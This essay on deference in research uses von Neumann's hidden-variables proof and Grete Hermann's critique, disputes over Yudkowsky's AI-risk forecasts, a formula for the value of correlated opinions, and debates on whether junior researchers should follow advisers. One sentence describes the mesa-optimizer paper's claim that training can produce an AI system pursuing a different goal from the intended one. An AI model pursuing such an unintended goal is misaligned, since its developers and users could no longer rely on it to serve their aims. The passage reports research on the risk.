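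Hidden variables would sort the atoms into finer groups in which every atom gives the same result, so the average for each group is that result. If averages add in every possible group, including these, the individual results must add as well.

Mermin (1993), in *Hidden Variables and the Two Theorems of John Bell*, uses the spin of a particle to show that definite values can't always obey the addition rule. Spin is a magnetic property, which physicists can measure along any direction by sending an atom between magnets turned to that direction. In convenient units the result is always +1 or −1. If x and y are two directions at right angles, the sum of the x and y components is √2 times the component along the diagonal between them. Measuring the sum therefore means turning the magnets to the diagonal, and the result is always +√2 or −√2, about ±1.41. But two numbers that are each +1 or −1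 can only add up to −2, 0 or 2, so no atom can have definite values for all three quantities that obey the addition rule.

A hidden-variable theory need not satisfy this additivity rule. Suppose someone prepares 1,000 atoms so that the x component is always +1. Quantum mechanics predicts that the y component will be +1 in about 500 of them and −1 in the rest, and that the sum will be +1.41 in about 854 and −1.41 in about 146. The averages are 1, 0 and 1, so they add, but the values in a single atom don't.

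Bell found a simple model that gives every atom definite values and still yields these figures, and Mermin gives an even simpler one. In Mermin's model, each atom has two arrows of equal length. The first points in the direction along which the atoms were prepared, here x. The second points in a random direction and is the atom's hidden variable. A spin measurement along some direction gives +1 if the sum of the two arrows points less than 90 degrees away from that direction, and −1 if it points more than 90 degrees away. Along x the result is always +1. Along y the first arrow has no effect, so the random arrow gives +1 half the time. Along the diagonal the first arrow makes +1 more likely, and about 85.4% of atoms give that result. The model matches quantum mechanics for every direction. It covers only a single spin, but von Neumann's argument was supposed to rule out even that.

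### Hermann's objection

Hermann wrote that the proof "stands or falls with this assumption" (translation quoted in Mermin and Schack, 2018, *Homer nodded*). She agreed that averages add in any group of atoms with the same wave function, the mathematical description quantum mechanics gives of them. This follows from the theory's formula for averages. But the formula does not show that averages still add in a smaller group, picked out by some feature physicists have yet to discover. Von Neumann was entitled to assume this only if no such feature affects the results, which was what he wanted to prove. Hermann therefore called the proof circular.

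In 1968, the historian Max Jammer wrote to Hermann that relying on too narrow an assumption is different from arguing in a circle. According to Reichenberger (2024), in *Grete Hermann's ethical philosophy of physics*, she replied that he might be right and that she was willing to drop the charge of circularity. Her main point had been that von Neumann drew his conclusion too hastily.

A physicist in 1935 could judge Hermann's objection without knowing who she was, because she had named one premise. Anyone with von Neumann's book could find it, see where he used it and look for his reason. A sceptical reader could also have tried to build a counterexample, and the model with two arrows takes only a little geometry. Neither rechecking the algebra nor running a proof-checking program would have exposed the problem, because the theorem does follow from its premises. *John Bell and the Nature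 of the Quantum World* (2014) reports that Simon Kochen and Ernst Specker also had doubts about this premise, the addition rule, when they read the proof in 1961, before Bell had published anything on it.

### Bohm and Bell

In Bohm's theory, particles always have definite positions and a wave guides their motion. The theory makes the same predictions as ordinary quantum mechanics, but it avoids von Neumann's conclusion because a measurement does not always reveal a value that existed beforehand. Bub (2010), in *Von Neumann's 'No Hidden Variables' Proof*, retells Bohm's example of a particle in a box, which can be at rest even though it has a lot of energy. Measuring its momentum changes the guiding wave and sets the particle moving, so the experimenter gets one of the non-zero values that quantum mechanics predicts. Bohm wrote that von Neumann had considered too narrow a class of hidden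 variables.

Bell was a young physicist when he read Bohm's papers and concluded that von Neumann must have made a mistake. He could not check, because von Neumann's book did not appear in English until 1955. When he later wrote up the flaw, the manuscript lay in a drawer at the journal's office for over a year. In *On the Problem of Hidden Variables in Quantum Mechanics* (1966), Bell pointed out that hidden variables only have to reproduce the addition rule after averaging. He also remarked that doubts about the proof had been spreading since 1952. Bohm's theory, which did what von Neumann had supposedly ruled out, seems to have shaken physicists' confidence more than a correct logical objection had. Yet Bell could still quote a recent claim that von Neumann had given the question an "early and rather decisive answer".

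### Did deference keep physicists quiet?

There is good evidence that von Neumann's name discouraged people. Mermin says that generations of graduate students who might have tried to build hidden-variable theories were "beaten into submission" with the proof. Seevinck (2016), in *Challenging the gospel*, writes that the proof acquired "cult" status and that Hermann's criticism had no impact. The strongest evidence comes from Louis de Broglie, a Nobel laureate who had proposed an early version of Bohm's theory in the 1920s. In 1953 he admitted that he had overrated the generality of von Neumann's theorem, which did not exclude the kind of theory he had proposed.

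Leading physicists did read Hermann, however. Dieks (2018), in *Von Neumann's Impossibility Proof*, describes the responses to a manuscript she sent out in 1933. Paul Dirac apparently never answered, but Niels Bohr, Werner Heisenberg and the young Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker took it seriously and discussed a joint reply. Weizsäcker, writing partly on Bohr's behalf, conceded at once that the mathematics alone could not exclude a deterministic extension of quantum mechanics, though he thought there were strong physical reasons against one. Hermann noted with surprise that he had not contested her point. She then argued with Heisenberg for months, and in June 1934 wrote to her mother that he had been right and that hidden variables were physically unacceptable.

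Hermann was a follower of Kant and wanted to save the principle that every event has a cause. In her 1935 essay, she argued that quantum mechanics already satisfies this principle, because after a measurement one can trace what led to the result, even though nobody could have predicted it. The essay therefore gave no encouragement to anyone who wanted to look for hidden variables. Its criticism of von Neumann was a short section in small print. The essay appeared in a philosophical series that few physicists read, and her four-page summary in *Die Naturwissenschaften*, which they did read, didn't mention von Neumann.

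She also had more urgent things to do. She belonged to a socialist group that the Nazis had banned, helped move its boarding school to Denmark, and fled to Britain around the end of 1937. Reichenberger argues that politics drove her thinking and notes that only a tiny fraction of her writing is about quantum mechanics. Some people still remembered her objection. *Beyond method* (2021) reproduces an outline from the correspondence between the philosophers Paul Feyerabend and Karl Popper that lists hers alongside those of Bohm and de Broglie.

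Physicists had another reason not to care. Quantum mechanics was solving one problem after another, and nobody had a fully developed hidden-variable theory until Bohm published his in 1952. Even that theory predicted nothing new, and Golub and Lamoreaux (2024), in *Hidden Variables*, recall that Wolfgang Pauli called it an "uncashable check". A physicist in 1935 could sensibly work on something else without believing that von Neumann had settled the matter, but it was a mistake to pass on that judgement about what was worth pursuing as if it were a theorem.

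Deference helps explain why that mistake lasted, but it doesn't explain well why so few people read Hermann's essay. Weizsäcker made his concession in a private letter, so a student who heard that von Neumann had proved hidden variables impossible had no way of knowing that people close to Bohr had agreed, the year after the book came out, that the mathematics did not show this.

### Did von Neumann make a mistake?

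Bell eventually called the proof "foolish", and most researchers accept his criticism, but Bub and Dieks do not. Bub notes that the sum of two incompatible quantities has no obvious meaning, since nobody can measure both and add the results. He thinks von Neumann defined R + S as the quantity whose average in every group equals the average of R plus the average of S. On this reading, the addition rule is true by definition and cannot be a mistake.

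On this reading, von Neumann's real assumption came later, when he represented each physical quantity by a mathematical object called an operator, and the sum of two quantities by the sum of their operators. In the spin example, a hidden-variable theory can contain a quantity equal to the x value plus the y value, which is −2, 0 or 2, but magnets turned to the diagonal don't measure it. The theorem would then show that any hidden-variable theory has to break the link between quantities and operators, as Bohm's does for momentum. Dieks adds that von Neumann never claimed to have excluded hidden variables altogether. In the same book, von Neumann wrote that it would be an exaggeration to say causality was finished, and that quantum mechanics might be false, though he thought this very unlikely.

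Mermin and Schack reply that the operators already define the sum. R + S is the quantity that belongs to the summed operator, and for spin, the diagonal magnets measure that quantity. The addition rule is then a substantive claim. It holds for ordinary quantum groups, but one can give it up for the finer groups without changing anything else in quantum mechanics. Von Neumann blamed the rules about operators for the contradiction and never considered this option. Mermin and Schack also point out that his own derivation first forms sums using operators and then applies the addition rule to them.

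Nobody in this exchange disputes the mathematics or thinks the theorem rules out Bohm's theory. The participants disagree about which statement von Neumann meant as the definition of a sum, and so about whether he overlooked something. His remarks on causality support Dieks. But he also wrote that the established results of quantum mechanics "can never be re-derived" with hidden variables, and Bohm re-derived them. Bub interprets that sentence using the remarks about operators that follow it, while Dieks begins his quotation just after it. The debate has continued, and *von Neumann's Theorem Revisited* (2021) concludes in favor of Bub and Dieks.

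On either reading, Hermann was right that mathematics alone could not exclude hidden variables. But if Bub and Dieks are correct, von Neumann already agreed with her on that point, and she partly misread his argument.

### The critics nobody remembers

People mostly retell stories like this one when the critic turns out to be right, so a junior researcher who reads them may overestimate the chance that an objection to a famous result is correct. Suppose, to invent some numbers, that 1,000 junior researchers object to well-known results and 10 of them are right. Historians later write about 9 of those 10 and only one of the 990 who were wrong. Of the critics in the histories, 9 in 10 were right, compared with 1 in 100 of all the critics.

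New critics also cite Hermann as a precedent. Bell is best known for a different theorem, published in 1964, which shows roughly that no hidden-variable theory can match all the predictions of quantum mechanics unless distant particles can influence each other. *Oversights in the Respective Theorems of von Neumann and Bell are Homologous* (2017) cites Hermann and claims that Bell repeated von Neumann's mistake by combining results from experiments that nobody can carry out together. This objection also names a premise that a reader can check, but it fails because the hidden-variable theories Bell considered assign each pair of particles a result for every one of those experiments. These results are ordinary numbers, and the average of a sum of ordinary numbers is always the sum of their averages, so Bell never had to assume anything about a further experiment that measures the sum directly.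 In November 2026, *Provability of Consistency* appealed to Hermann and Bell in attacking another of von Neumann's views, about whether a mathematical theory can prove its own consistency, but the precedent is no evidence that this attack succeeds.

Some critics who were right must be missing from the histories too. Hermann might have been one of them if Bell had not made the same point and Jammer had not drawn attention to her essay in 1974. To find out how often junior critics are right, someone would have to collect their objections before anyone knew which were correct. The collection would have to include objections that went unanswered, as Hermann's letter to Dirac apparently did.

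## Deferring to a founder: Eliezer Yudkowsky and AI risk

Eliezer Yudkowsky is an American writer who has argued since the early 2000s that an AI system far more capable than people could kill everyone if nobody has found a way to give it the right goals. He has no university degree. In 2000 he co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and his essays on reasoning and AI brought many people into the field. In April 2022 he published an essay about "death with dignity", in which he treated human extinction from AI as almost certain. The essay offered little new argument but alarmed many readers, presumably because of who had written it.

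Newcomers had reasons to give Yudkowsky's judgement special weight. He had probably thought about AI risk for longer than anyone else, and he and the philosopher Nick Bostrom had done the most to develop the case for taking it seriously, at a time when few academics would discuss it. Some of Goldman's other kinds of evidence were thin. For example, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) introduces him as "the foremost researcher on Friendly AI", meaning AI that is safe by design, but the book was published by MIRI, which he co-founded. A newcomer who couldn't settle the arguments herself had to rely mainly on his track record.

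### Garfinkel's case against extra deference

In *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022), Ben Garfinkel, who works on AI governance, argued that this record did not justify giving Yudkowsky's view of AI risk more weight than that of anyone else who is smart and has spent a lot of time on the subject. Garfinkel himself put the chance of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI this century at a low to middle single-digit percentage. He still recommended reading Yudkowsky's arguments, and he noted that Yudkowsky does not ask for deference and has often warned against it. But he feared that newcomers, who know least about the range of expert opinion, were picking up the belief that doom is nearly certain from one prominent person, or from others who had picked it up from him. If that estimate was too high, they would suffer needless distress and neglect other dangers.

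Two of Garfinkel's examples are forecasts that clearly failed. In 1999, when Yudkowsky was about 20, he expected molecular nanotechnology, which would build things atom by atom, "no later than 2010", and thought it would probably lead to human extinction. As Garfinkel understands it, this was a large part of the reason for founding the institute, which first set out to build a superintelligent AI before anyone could misuse nanotechnology. In 2001 Yudkowsky apparently expected his small team to produce an AI that would surpass humans between 2005 and 2020, "probably around 2008 or 2010". The institute began developing a programming language for this AI, called Flare, and announced that Flare would solve problems no other language realistically could. Little of this work has clearly helped the people who later built advanced AI.

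The other examples are easier to dispute. Garfinkel thinks Yudkowsky was far too confident about how AI would develop when he debated the economist Robin Hanson, starting in 2008. By the early 2010s Yudkowsky put the chance of doom at around 50%, though his arguments relied on a sudden jump in AI capability that he had not shown to be likely. Around 2016 he emphasized "coherence arguments". These start from a theorem that an agent with consistent preferences acts as if it were maximizing a single numerical score, and the conclusion drawn from it is that advanced AI will pursue goals relentlessly. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, had objected that almost any behaviour maximizes some score, so the theorem predicts very little. Garfinkel's last complaint was that, as far as he knew, Yudkowsky had never publicly taken this mixed record into account.

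Garfinkel called the examples "cherry-picked" and said that a full review would surely reflect better on Yudkowsky. He had not properly read some of the old documents, and he put the chance that he would later want to correct something at about 50%. He defended the selection because Yudkowsky already enjoyed great respect and often drew attention to his own successes. When people complained that the examples were old, Garfinkel replied that only old forecasts of this kind have had time to turn out clearly right or wrong.

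After a long discussion in the comments, Garfinkel published a list of things he would change. He had not really argued for the step from "Yudkowsky's record is mixed" to "Yudkowsky deserves no extra weight", and he thought he should have either defended it or presented the post as some evidence about reliability. He had also failed to explain how he chose the examples. Some years earlier, he had read old papers and mailing lists and formed the impression that a dramatic, confident prediction had guided each stage of Yudkowsky's career, and he then wrote down the cases that came to mind. He would now say only that high confidence in sudden jumps in AI capability was unreasonable in the 2000s, when people who expected them had not yet answered many of the counterarguments. He might drop the coherence example, because Shah and another commenter had shown him a more charitable reading.

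He did not withdraw the charge that Yudkowsky was overconfident. When some readers compared the nanotechnology forecast to a silly school essay, he replied that few people of that age conclude that a technology will soon kill everyone and then spend years of their working life trying to prevent it. The forecast also closely resembles what Yudkowsky now predicts about AI.

That resemblance makes the forecast relevant, but two clear failures from Yudkowsky's late teens and early twenties can't show how often he is wrong unless we know how many predictions he made. They are a good reason not to take a figure of 99% from him at face value, but a newcomer can't use them to decide whether to replace it with 90% or 20%. They also don't show that other researchers would have done better, since most of them published no forecasts about advanced AI in 2001.

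### The debate with Robin Hanson

A fairer test is to take one long document and score every claim in it that later events have settled. Yudkowsky's debate with Hanson suits this because both men answered the same questions. They argued on a blog in late 2008 and in person in June 2011. In *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Scott Alexander (2022) likens the debate's iconic status among transhumanists to that of the Scopes Trial. The debate was about "FOOM", Yudkowsky's name for a burst of self-improvement in which one AI system would leave everyone else far behind within weeks or even hours.

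In the scenario Yudkowsky described in 2011 as "a brain in a box in a basement", a small team has a few deep insights and writes an AI on modest hardware. The AI then rewrites its own code until it is far smarter than anyone. Hanson expected progress to come from many small improvements, which AI developers would copy, buy and sell, so the whole economy would speed up together. He asked Yudkowsky about economic output growing by twenty orders of magnitude in a week. Yudkowsky answered that this sounded wrong except for the very end of the process, once the AI had nanotechnology, and that reaching the critical point would take some years.

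Garfinkel found the reasons for this picture weak. Yudkowsky had pointed out, for instance, that a human genome fits in less than a gigabyte and that a small change in brain design seems to separate humans from chimpanzees. Garfinkel accepted that about ten million lines of code could in principle produce a system as capable as a person. But a short program might still need an enormous amount of computing power to learn anything.

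*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* (2023) reviews the 700-page record of the debate and compares, for each prediction, how much the next 15 years would have surprised each man's followers. Yudkowsky did better on two predictions. Hanson had praised Cyc, a project to give a computer common sense by typing in facts one at a time, and Yudkowsky had correctly dismissed it. Hanson had also thought it slightly more likely that the first human-level machines would be computer copies of scanned brains, which remain as distant as they were in 2008.

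Hanson did better on how AI would improve. Yudkowsky guessed that a mind about as smart as a person's could run on a desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps even 1996, and expected better algorithms to matter much more than hardware. Modern AI took off in 2012, when researchers used graphics chips to make neural networks, an old kind of program, much bigger. By 2020, the computing power used in the largest training runs had been doubling about every six months. Yudkowsky also expected developers to find it hard to transfer knowledge or improvements between AI systems, but they settled on very similar designs and now do this routinely.

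Overall, *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* gives Hanson a slight lead, but allows that someone who weighed the questions differently could call it a tie. Yudkowsky thinks events have favoured him. He says he expected general abilities to come from fairly simple designs, and that the designs turned out even simpler and more general than he had argued. The review found no clear statement of that prediction in the record. Some commenters on the review thought it was too early to judge most of the questions, or that Hanson would not have recognized the positions it attributed to him. When careful readers can't agree on what someone predicted, a newcomer can't learn much from that person's track record, whether good or bad.

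By late 2026, Yudkowsky looked plainly wrong about the small team and the cheap computer. The strongest public systems came from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which trained and ran them in data centres costing billions of dollars. The best models that anyone could download were only some months behind, and no small team had overtaken the leading companies. But AI was now writing most of the code at those companies and doing a growing share of their research. Yudkowsky had said that AI would speed up its own development, and Hanson had expected something similar across the whole economy. So far this has happened over months and years, with thousands of people involved, and economic output has not risen even tenfold. Yudkowsky's most extreme claims, however, were about an AI that had passed a critical point, and no system has clearly reached it, so how sudden the change would be is still an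 open question.

The same years made Yudkowsky's 2001 forecast look better. His range of dates was too early, and he was wrong about who would build the systems. But a newcomer in 2001 who took from him only the idea that very capable AI might arrive within her working life would have been better prepared than one who followed the many experts who thought the subject wasn't worth discussing. Progress in AI has not settled the dispute over coherence arguments, because that dispute is about what a theorem implies.

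### Weight on probabilities and weight on ideas

Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI, wrote the main reply in the comments on Garfinkel's post. He agreed that many people gave too much weight to Yudkowsky's views and that Yudkowsky tends to be overconfident. But he thought it plainly false that Yudkowsky deserved no more deference than any other smart person who had studied the subject. He wrote that breaking new ground is very different from forecasting the weather, and that "a mixed track record is the price of entry". He argued that researchers with no bad predictions had mostly made no big claims, often because they had not had the early insights. Ngo thought deference on large questions is mainly useful for deciding which ideas to take seriously, and that the exact probabilities matter less.

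Garfinkel answered that Yudkowsky could be an unusually original thinker even if his probabilities didn't deserve unusual weight. By 2022 Garfinkel's readers already took AI risk seriously, so they needed to know whether the chance of everyone dying soon was nearer 5% or 99%. He later added that the first person to take a theory seriously isn't always the best judge of whether it is true. That person has had the most time to think about the theory, but may also be attached to it, and may have accepted it early by believing more than the evidence supported.

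Shah gave an example in which the probability matters a great deal. He had heard second-hand that Yudkowsky put the chance of doom from AI at about 99.99%. At that probability, preventing a pandemic that would wipe out humanity does lasting good in only one future out of 10,000, because in all the others AI kills everyone anyway. At a 50% chance of doom, the same work does lasting good in half of all futures. A funder dividing money between pandemics and AI would therefore choose very differently depending on which number she adopted.

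Ngo answered that nobody should adopt one of a person's estimates without the beliefs that go with it. Yudkowsky seemed to think that AI risk was very high and that more money would do little to reduce it. Combining different people's estimates one question at a time can produce a conclusion that none of them would accept. In a made-up example, a founder thinks that catastrophe is 99% likely and that a research programme would remove 1% of the risk, while a sceptic thinks that catastrophe is 5% likely and that the programme would remove 20% of the risk. Each of them expects the programme to lower the chance of catastrophe by about one percentage point. Someone who averages their answers to each question gets a 52% risk and a 10.5% reduction, and so expects a fall of about 5.5 points.

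In a follow-up post, *Making decisions using multiple worldviews*, Richard Ngo (2022) proposed deferring to people's advice instead. The newcomer works out what each person would advise her to do and gives each plan a share of her time or money, according to how useful that person's advice has been. Overconfidence does less damage under this method, because someone who is 90% sure that a technology is coming and someone who is 50% sure will probably both recommend preparing for it. Ngo also thought the method would discourage circles in which everyone adopts everyone else's opinion.

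Under Ngo's method, a funder still has to decide how much trust Yudkowsky has earned, which is the question Garfinkel raised, as Shah pointed out in the comments. Lowering Yudkowsky's share from 50% to 30% moves a fifth of her budget. Ngo concedes that advice is harder to score than predictions, because people usually see the results only of the advice they followed.

 

Whether Garfinkel or Ngo is right depends on what the newcomer has to decide. Yudkowsky's originality is a good reason to start with him when she is choosing what to read or which arguments deserve a reply, but his record of overconfidence counts against adopting his probability estimates. Deciding what to work on is harder because it means acting on his advice, and some of his early followers have since described what happened when they did.

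### Following a founder into decision theory

One of them is Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who in 2016 was working on decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose. When people asked why, he would say that the theory might show what kinds of agent are possible, and so how to set an AI's values. In *The problem of graceful deference* (Benson-Tilsen, 2025), he wishes he had answered, "Mainly because Yudkowsky has been working on that". He also found the subject interesting and knew mathematics. The explanation he gave was true too, but it hid how much he had deferred to Yudkowsky in choosing the subject.

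Benson-Tilsen still considers Yudkowsky the best strategic thinker on the extinction risk from AI. But he thinks the people around Yudkowsky put too much effort into technical research and too little into persuading the world not to build dangerous AI. He calls this a correlated failure, in which many people made the same mistake at once because they were deferring to the same person. Even if decision theory was a good bet for a few researchers, a field also needs people who try other things.

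Copying also makes such a mistake harder to correct. Benson-Tilsen points out in *Dangers of deference* (2022) that a borrowed opinion comes without the detailed reasons behind it, so its holder can't tell which new evidence should change it. Someone who studies decision theory because Yudkowsky does may not know what result should make them stop.

Benson-Tilsen thinks people cannot give up deferring, so he asks them to say openly when they do it. If a researcher says that she expects human-level AI within ten years mainly because two specific people do, a critic can argue with those two. Otherwise the critic faces a consensus that nobody in particular has to defend. *Tools for deferring gracefully*, his sequel, suggests naming the source of an idea, saying what would make one stop trusting that source, and giving the probability one held before hearing other people's. He had mentored many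 newcomers and seen them go around workshops asking established researchers what was important. He never found a way to make them see that they were "downloading a consensus".

A commenter worried that this would let people dodge criticism, because it is healthy for someone to defend a position with the best arguments available. Benson-Tilsen agreed that people should usually give the real cause of a belief and then the best argument for it.

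Wei Dai, a computer scientist who had taken part in the same discussions for years, objected to people deferring to Yudkowsky on strategy at all, not just to how they did it. In the comments on Benson-Tilsen's post, he listed errors by Yudkowsky that he said were obvious at the time. Yudkowsky had aimed to win by building safe AI first, without worrying enough that this would inspire others to join the race. He had thought a small team could win while also bearing the extra burden of safety. He had underestimated how hard the problems were, including decision theory, which remains unsolved. He had concentrated on AI systems seizing power and neglected other ways that AI could go badly. Dai also held him partly responsible for the deference, because he wrote so confidently and didn't push back when people deferred to him. Garfinkel, by contrast, says Yudkowsky often warned against deference.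 Dai and Garfinkel may both be right if readers noticed the confident tone more than the warnings.

Benson-Tilsen replied that each of these questions could take up a career, and that a young person new to the field could not become an expert on all of them. Dai answered that Yudkowsky had been young too, and that later arrivals could build on what he and others had written. Dai suggested that Yudkowsky was good at explaining the background to strategic questions but less good at choosing a direction, and that people had wrongly taken the first skill as evidence of the second. Kahneman and Klein call this pattern fractionated expertise.

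Dai's list, like Garfinkel's, is a selection of misses, and Dai believes that events proved him right. But he says he argued against these choices in public at the time, and anyone can look up what he wrote. A newcomer in 2016 only needed to see that a well-informed person had specific objections, and to ask for answers to them before committing several years to the plan. They could do this without knowing whether Dai or Yudkowsky was the better strategist.

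### What twenty opinions are worth

A newcomer who hears the same view from twenty researchers may have fewer than twenty independent pieces of evidence, depending on how strongly the researchers' errors are correlated. Suppose n people each estimate some quantity, such as the year when AI will reach a certain level, and their errors all have the same variance v, a measure of how widely they scatter. Let r be the average correlation between two people's errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are always identical.

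The variance of the sum of the n errors has n terms of size v, one for each person, and n(n − 1) terms of average size rv, one for each ordered pair. Dividing the total by n² gives the variance of the average estimate:

v × (1 + (n − 1)r) ÷ n

The average of m independent estimates would have a variance of v ÷ m. Setting the two equal shows how many independent opinions the n correlated ones are worth:

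m = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r)

With 20 people and a correlation of 0.5, this is 20 ÷ 10.5, or about 1.9. Adding more people hardly helps, because at that correlation even a million opinions are worth less than two independent ones. Three people who had each worked out the answer independently would be more informative than the 20. If the correlation were 0.1, the 20 opinions would be worth about 6.9.

Nobody has measured r for opinions about AI risk, and it can't be inferred from agreement alone, since people may agree because they each found the right answer independently. But the formula shows what Benson-Tilsen's proposal could achieve. Suppose 15 of the 20 people copied their estimate from a founder in the group, and the other four worked theirs out alone. The average correlation is then about 0.63, and a listener who averages all 20 estimates has the equivalent of about 1.5 independent opinions.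 If the 15 say whom they are copying, she can count the founder once and average the five remaining estimates, which are equivalent to five independent opinions. Disclosure alone therefore more than triples the number of independent opinions she effectively has.

But it can't raise the value above five. That would require some of the 15 to investigate for themselves. Finnur Dellsén (2020) argues in *The Epistemic Value of Expert Autonomy* that people who serve as experts for a community should do this because, other things being equal, it makes their joint testimony more reliable, which helps both laypeople and experts in other fields. He does not think that everyone should always judge for themselves. He later described the argument as altruistic, applying only to people whom others might consult on the question.

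Outsiders benefit when experts judge independently. Suppose two experts each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 80% of the time, and both answers are equally likely beforehand. If the second expert copies the first, an outsider who hears them agree can be only 80% sure they are right. If they judge independently and agree, she can be about 94% sure (0.64 ÷ 0.68). They will disagree about a third of the time, and then she knows to look further. With three independent experts, the majority is right about 90% of the time.

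A second expert helps even if she is a junior researcher who is right only 60% of the time on her own. If she independently agrees with the senior researcher, the outsider can be about 86% sure that the senior is right, and if she disagrees, about 73% sure. She would be right more often if she copied the senior, but then the outsider would learn nothing from her answer. So she has good reason to report her independent impression when someone asks what the field thinks, even if she relies on the senior's view in her own decisions.

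In *Value of independence between experts*, Jack Wright (2024) disputes Dellsén's result and thinks the value of independence depends on how people combine expert opinions. He considers the expert committees that Norway and Sweden appoint to study a topic, deliberate and write a joint report, which often becomes the basis for a law. Committee members can correct each other's mistakes. If two experts in the example above shared their evidence and were then right 95% of the time, their joint answer would serve the outsider better than two separate answers that happened to agree. But a member who drops an objection only to keep the report unanimous adds nothing to it.

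A junior researcher can therefore read everything Yudkowsky has written and still be independent. Her agreement with him adds to the evidence as long as she would have said she was unconvinced if his arguments had failed to persuade her.

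## Should a new researcher follow an adviser's choice of problem?

Benson-Tilsen took up decision theory largely because Yudkowsky worked on it. Most new researchers face a more ordinary version of that choice, between pursuing their own ideas and working on what someone more experienced would prefer.

In 2021 Toby Shevlane, who was finishing a PhD in AI governance and had spent two and a half years at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, advised new researchers to listen to experienced ones. He wrote that 80–100% of a person's project ideas are bad early in a research career. He compared a new researcher to a startup founder, who should test a cheap version of a product on customers before building the real thing. For a new researcher, the customers are mostly senior researchers. He suggested writing down at least ten ideas, asking someone senior to pick the best few, and watching for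 real interest rather than politeness. A respected researcher's offer to supervise a particular project is a strong reason to do it. A beginner who looks for something the whole field has missed probably knows too little to find it.

A student who asks an adviser to rank her ideas defers less than one who asks for a topic, because the ideas are still her own. If nine in ten of her ideas are bad, a list of ten has about a 65% chance of containing at least one good one (1 − 0.9¹⁰), provided the ideas don't all share the same mistake. An experienced adviser may be able to help her find it.

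Shevlane's most successful paper grew out of a remark he made in a meeting. A colleague called the idea original, and his mentor Allan Dafoe liked it enough to co-write the paper. But when Shevlane first described his idea about controlled access to AI systems, colleagues were lukewarm. He started writing anyway, and they got excited when they saw a draft. He concluded that with more experience he could trust his own ideas a little more. Another possible lesson is that senior people judge short pitches badly, and if so, they will also misjudge some beginners' pitches. BlueDot Impact's *Unit 9*, part of a course on AI alignment, lists his advice as a resource.

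### How bad are beginners' ideas?

Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher trained as a physicist, replied that the advice needed caveats. He said that some young researchers have great ideas and should work on them, whatever most senior people think. He also thought that AI governance, as Dafoe studied it, divided fairly neatly into smaller problems that a junior person could take on, which was more typical of fields with an established paradigm. Much of Shevlane's formula seemed to him designed to win the attention of senior researchers, while the best early work in AI safety had come from people who followed their curiosity and ignored authority.

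Rohin Shah disagreed with all three points, though he was less sure about the one on governance. He thought that more than 95% of the students who start a PhD in AI at Berkeley, a very selective programme, have bad ideas in Shevlane's sense. They don't know the existing work, they misunderstand what the field is trying to do, or they lack the intuitions that come from running experiments, and cleverness rarely makes up for this. Shah had very rarely seen a first-year student's research intuitions beat a professor's, though he had seen it more often with students in their fourth year or later. He advised deferring for about three years and then trusting one's own intuitions.

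Kulveit estimated that about 20% of the students he met at ESPR, a selective summer programme, had generally good ideas while still at school or in their first year of university. All these percentages are personal estimates, and the two men may have meant different things by a good idea. Even if Kulveit is right, about four in five students in a very able group lacked generally good ideas. A student can't tell which group she is in just from liking her idea, since students with bad ideas like theirs too.

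Shah also predicted that over 80% of people who had finished the Berkeley PhD would call their first ideas significantly worse than their later ones. Kulveit pointed out that this wouldn't show they should have deferred, and that it would be more useful to ask whether they wished they had spent more time on problems from senior people and less on their own. Shah agreed that this was closer to the right question, but said that many students are too deferential throughout their PhD and might rightly answer no. He still expected very few to say that their first-year ideas were good and that they would have achieved more by ignoring their adviser. As far as the exchange shows, nobody had surveyed the graduates. A survey would also be biased, because graduates would judge their early ideas by the taste they had learned from their advisers.

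Another commenter asked whether the few exceptions might matter more than everyone else. The commenter recalled an interview in which Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, told beginners to trust their intuitions, because those with bad intuitions won't become good researchers anyway. The commenter suspected that Hinton had been lucky. If so, his example is misleading in the same way as the examples of critics whom historians remember because they were right. But if a few people with strong convictions produce most of the important advances, advice that helps the average student could still harm the field.

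Suppose, using invented numbers, that each of 20 students would produce work worth 1 unit under an adviser. Left alone, 19 would produce nothing of value and one would produce work worth V. The group produces 20 units if everyone defers and V if nobody does, so telling them all to trust themselves is better only if the exceptional student's work is worth more than 20 ordinary projects. That does happen in science, but the field may not lose that work by following Shah's advice. If the exceptional student's idea survives three years of working on other people's problems, she will start on it later but be better prepared to carry it out.

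The two men also disagreed about actual cases. Kulveit's examples of excellent early-career work were the "mesa-optimizers" paper and several posts by John Wentworth. The 2019 paper argues that training an AI system to do well on one goal can produce a system that pursues a different one. Shah thought it fitted Shevlane's formula pretty well because, as he understood it, the junior authors had talked a lot with researchers at MIRI and elsewhere while writing it. He didn't know Wentworth's history and suspected that Wentworth hadn't been junior, but agreed that the posts were a good counterexample if he had been. Two successes can't settle how often beginners should ignore advice, since nobody had listed the failed projects. The mesa-optimizers paper does show that a junior researcher can get a lot of feedback from senior people and still produce something new.

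### When training replaces the question

Kulveit's strongest objection was that the three years can change which question a student wants to work on. Most people can retrain their intuitions a good deal in that time, which is partly the purpose of a PhD. This is dangerous when nobody is an expert on the question she cares about but plenty of people are experts on something close to it. She may then switch to a question that has supervisors and journals, come to prefer it, and by the fourth year no longer feel that she gave anything up.

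Kulveit said that for decades, young physicists who wondered what quantum mechanics meant were told that the subject was a distasteful mix of physics and philosophy and that real physicists calculate, so they learned to enjoy difficult integrals instead. He guessed that otherwise much of the basis of quantum computing could have appeared far sooner. Shah called this a just-so story, though he said he didn't know the area well enough to assess it. Mermin's remark about what physicists did to graduate students with von Neumann's proof is independent evidence for part of Kulveit's account. It is much harder to show that quantum computing would have come earlier, because that also depended on computer science that barely existed in the 1930s.

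John Bell's career fits both Shah's advice and Kulveit's complaint. Bell earned his living in accelerator and particle physics and worked on the foundations of quantum mechanics on the side, so he got research training without giving up his question. Shah similarly suggests that people whose question has no experts might do research in an unrelated area for a couple of years and then return to it. He said he couldn't really imagine losing a driving question that way and was puzzled about how it happens to others, though he accepted that some people absorb the culture around them and forget what they cared about. Someone who has never felt this pull is poorly placed to judge how common it is. But Kulveit gave no figures either, and some students drop a question because they have learned that it was confused.

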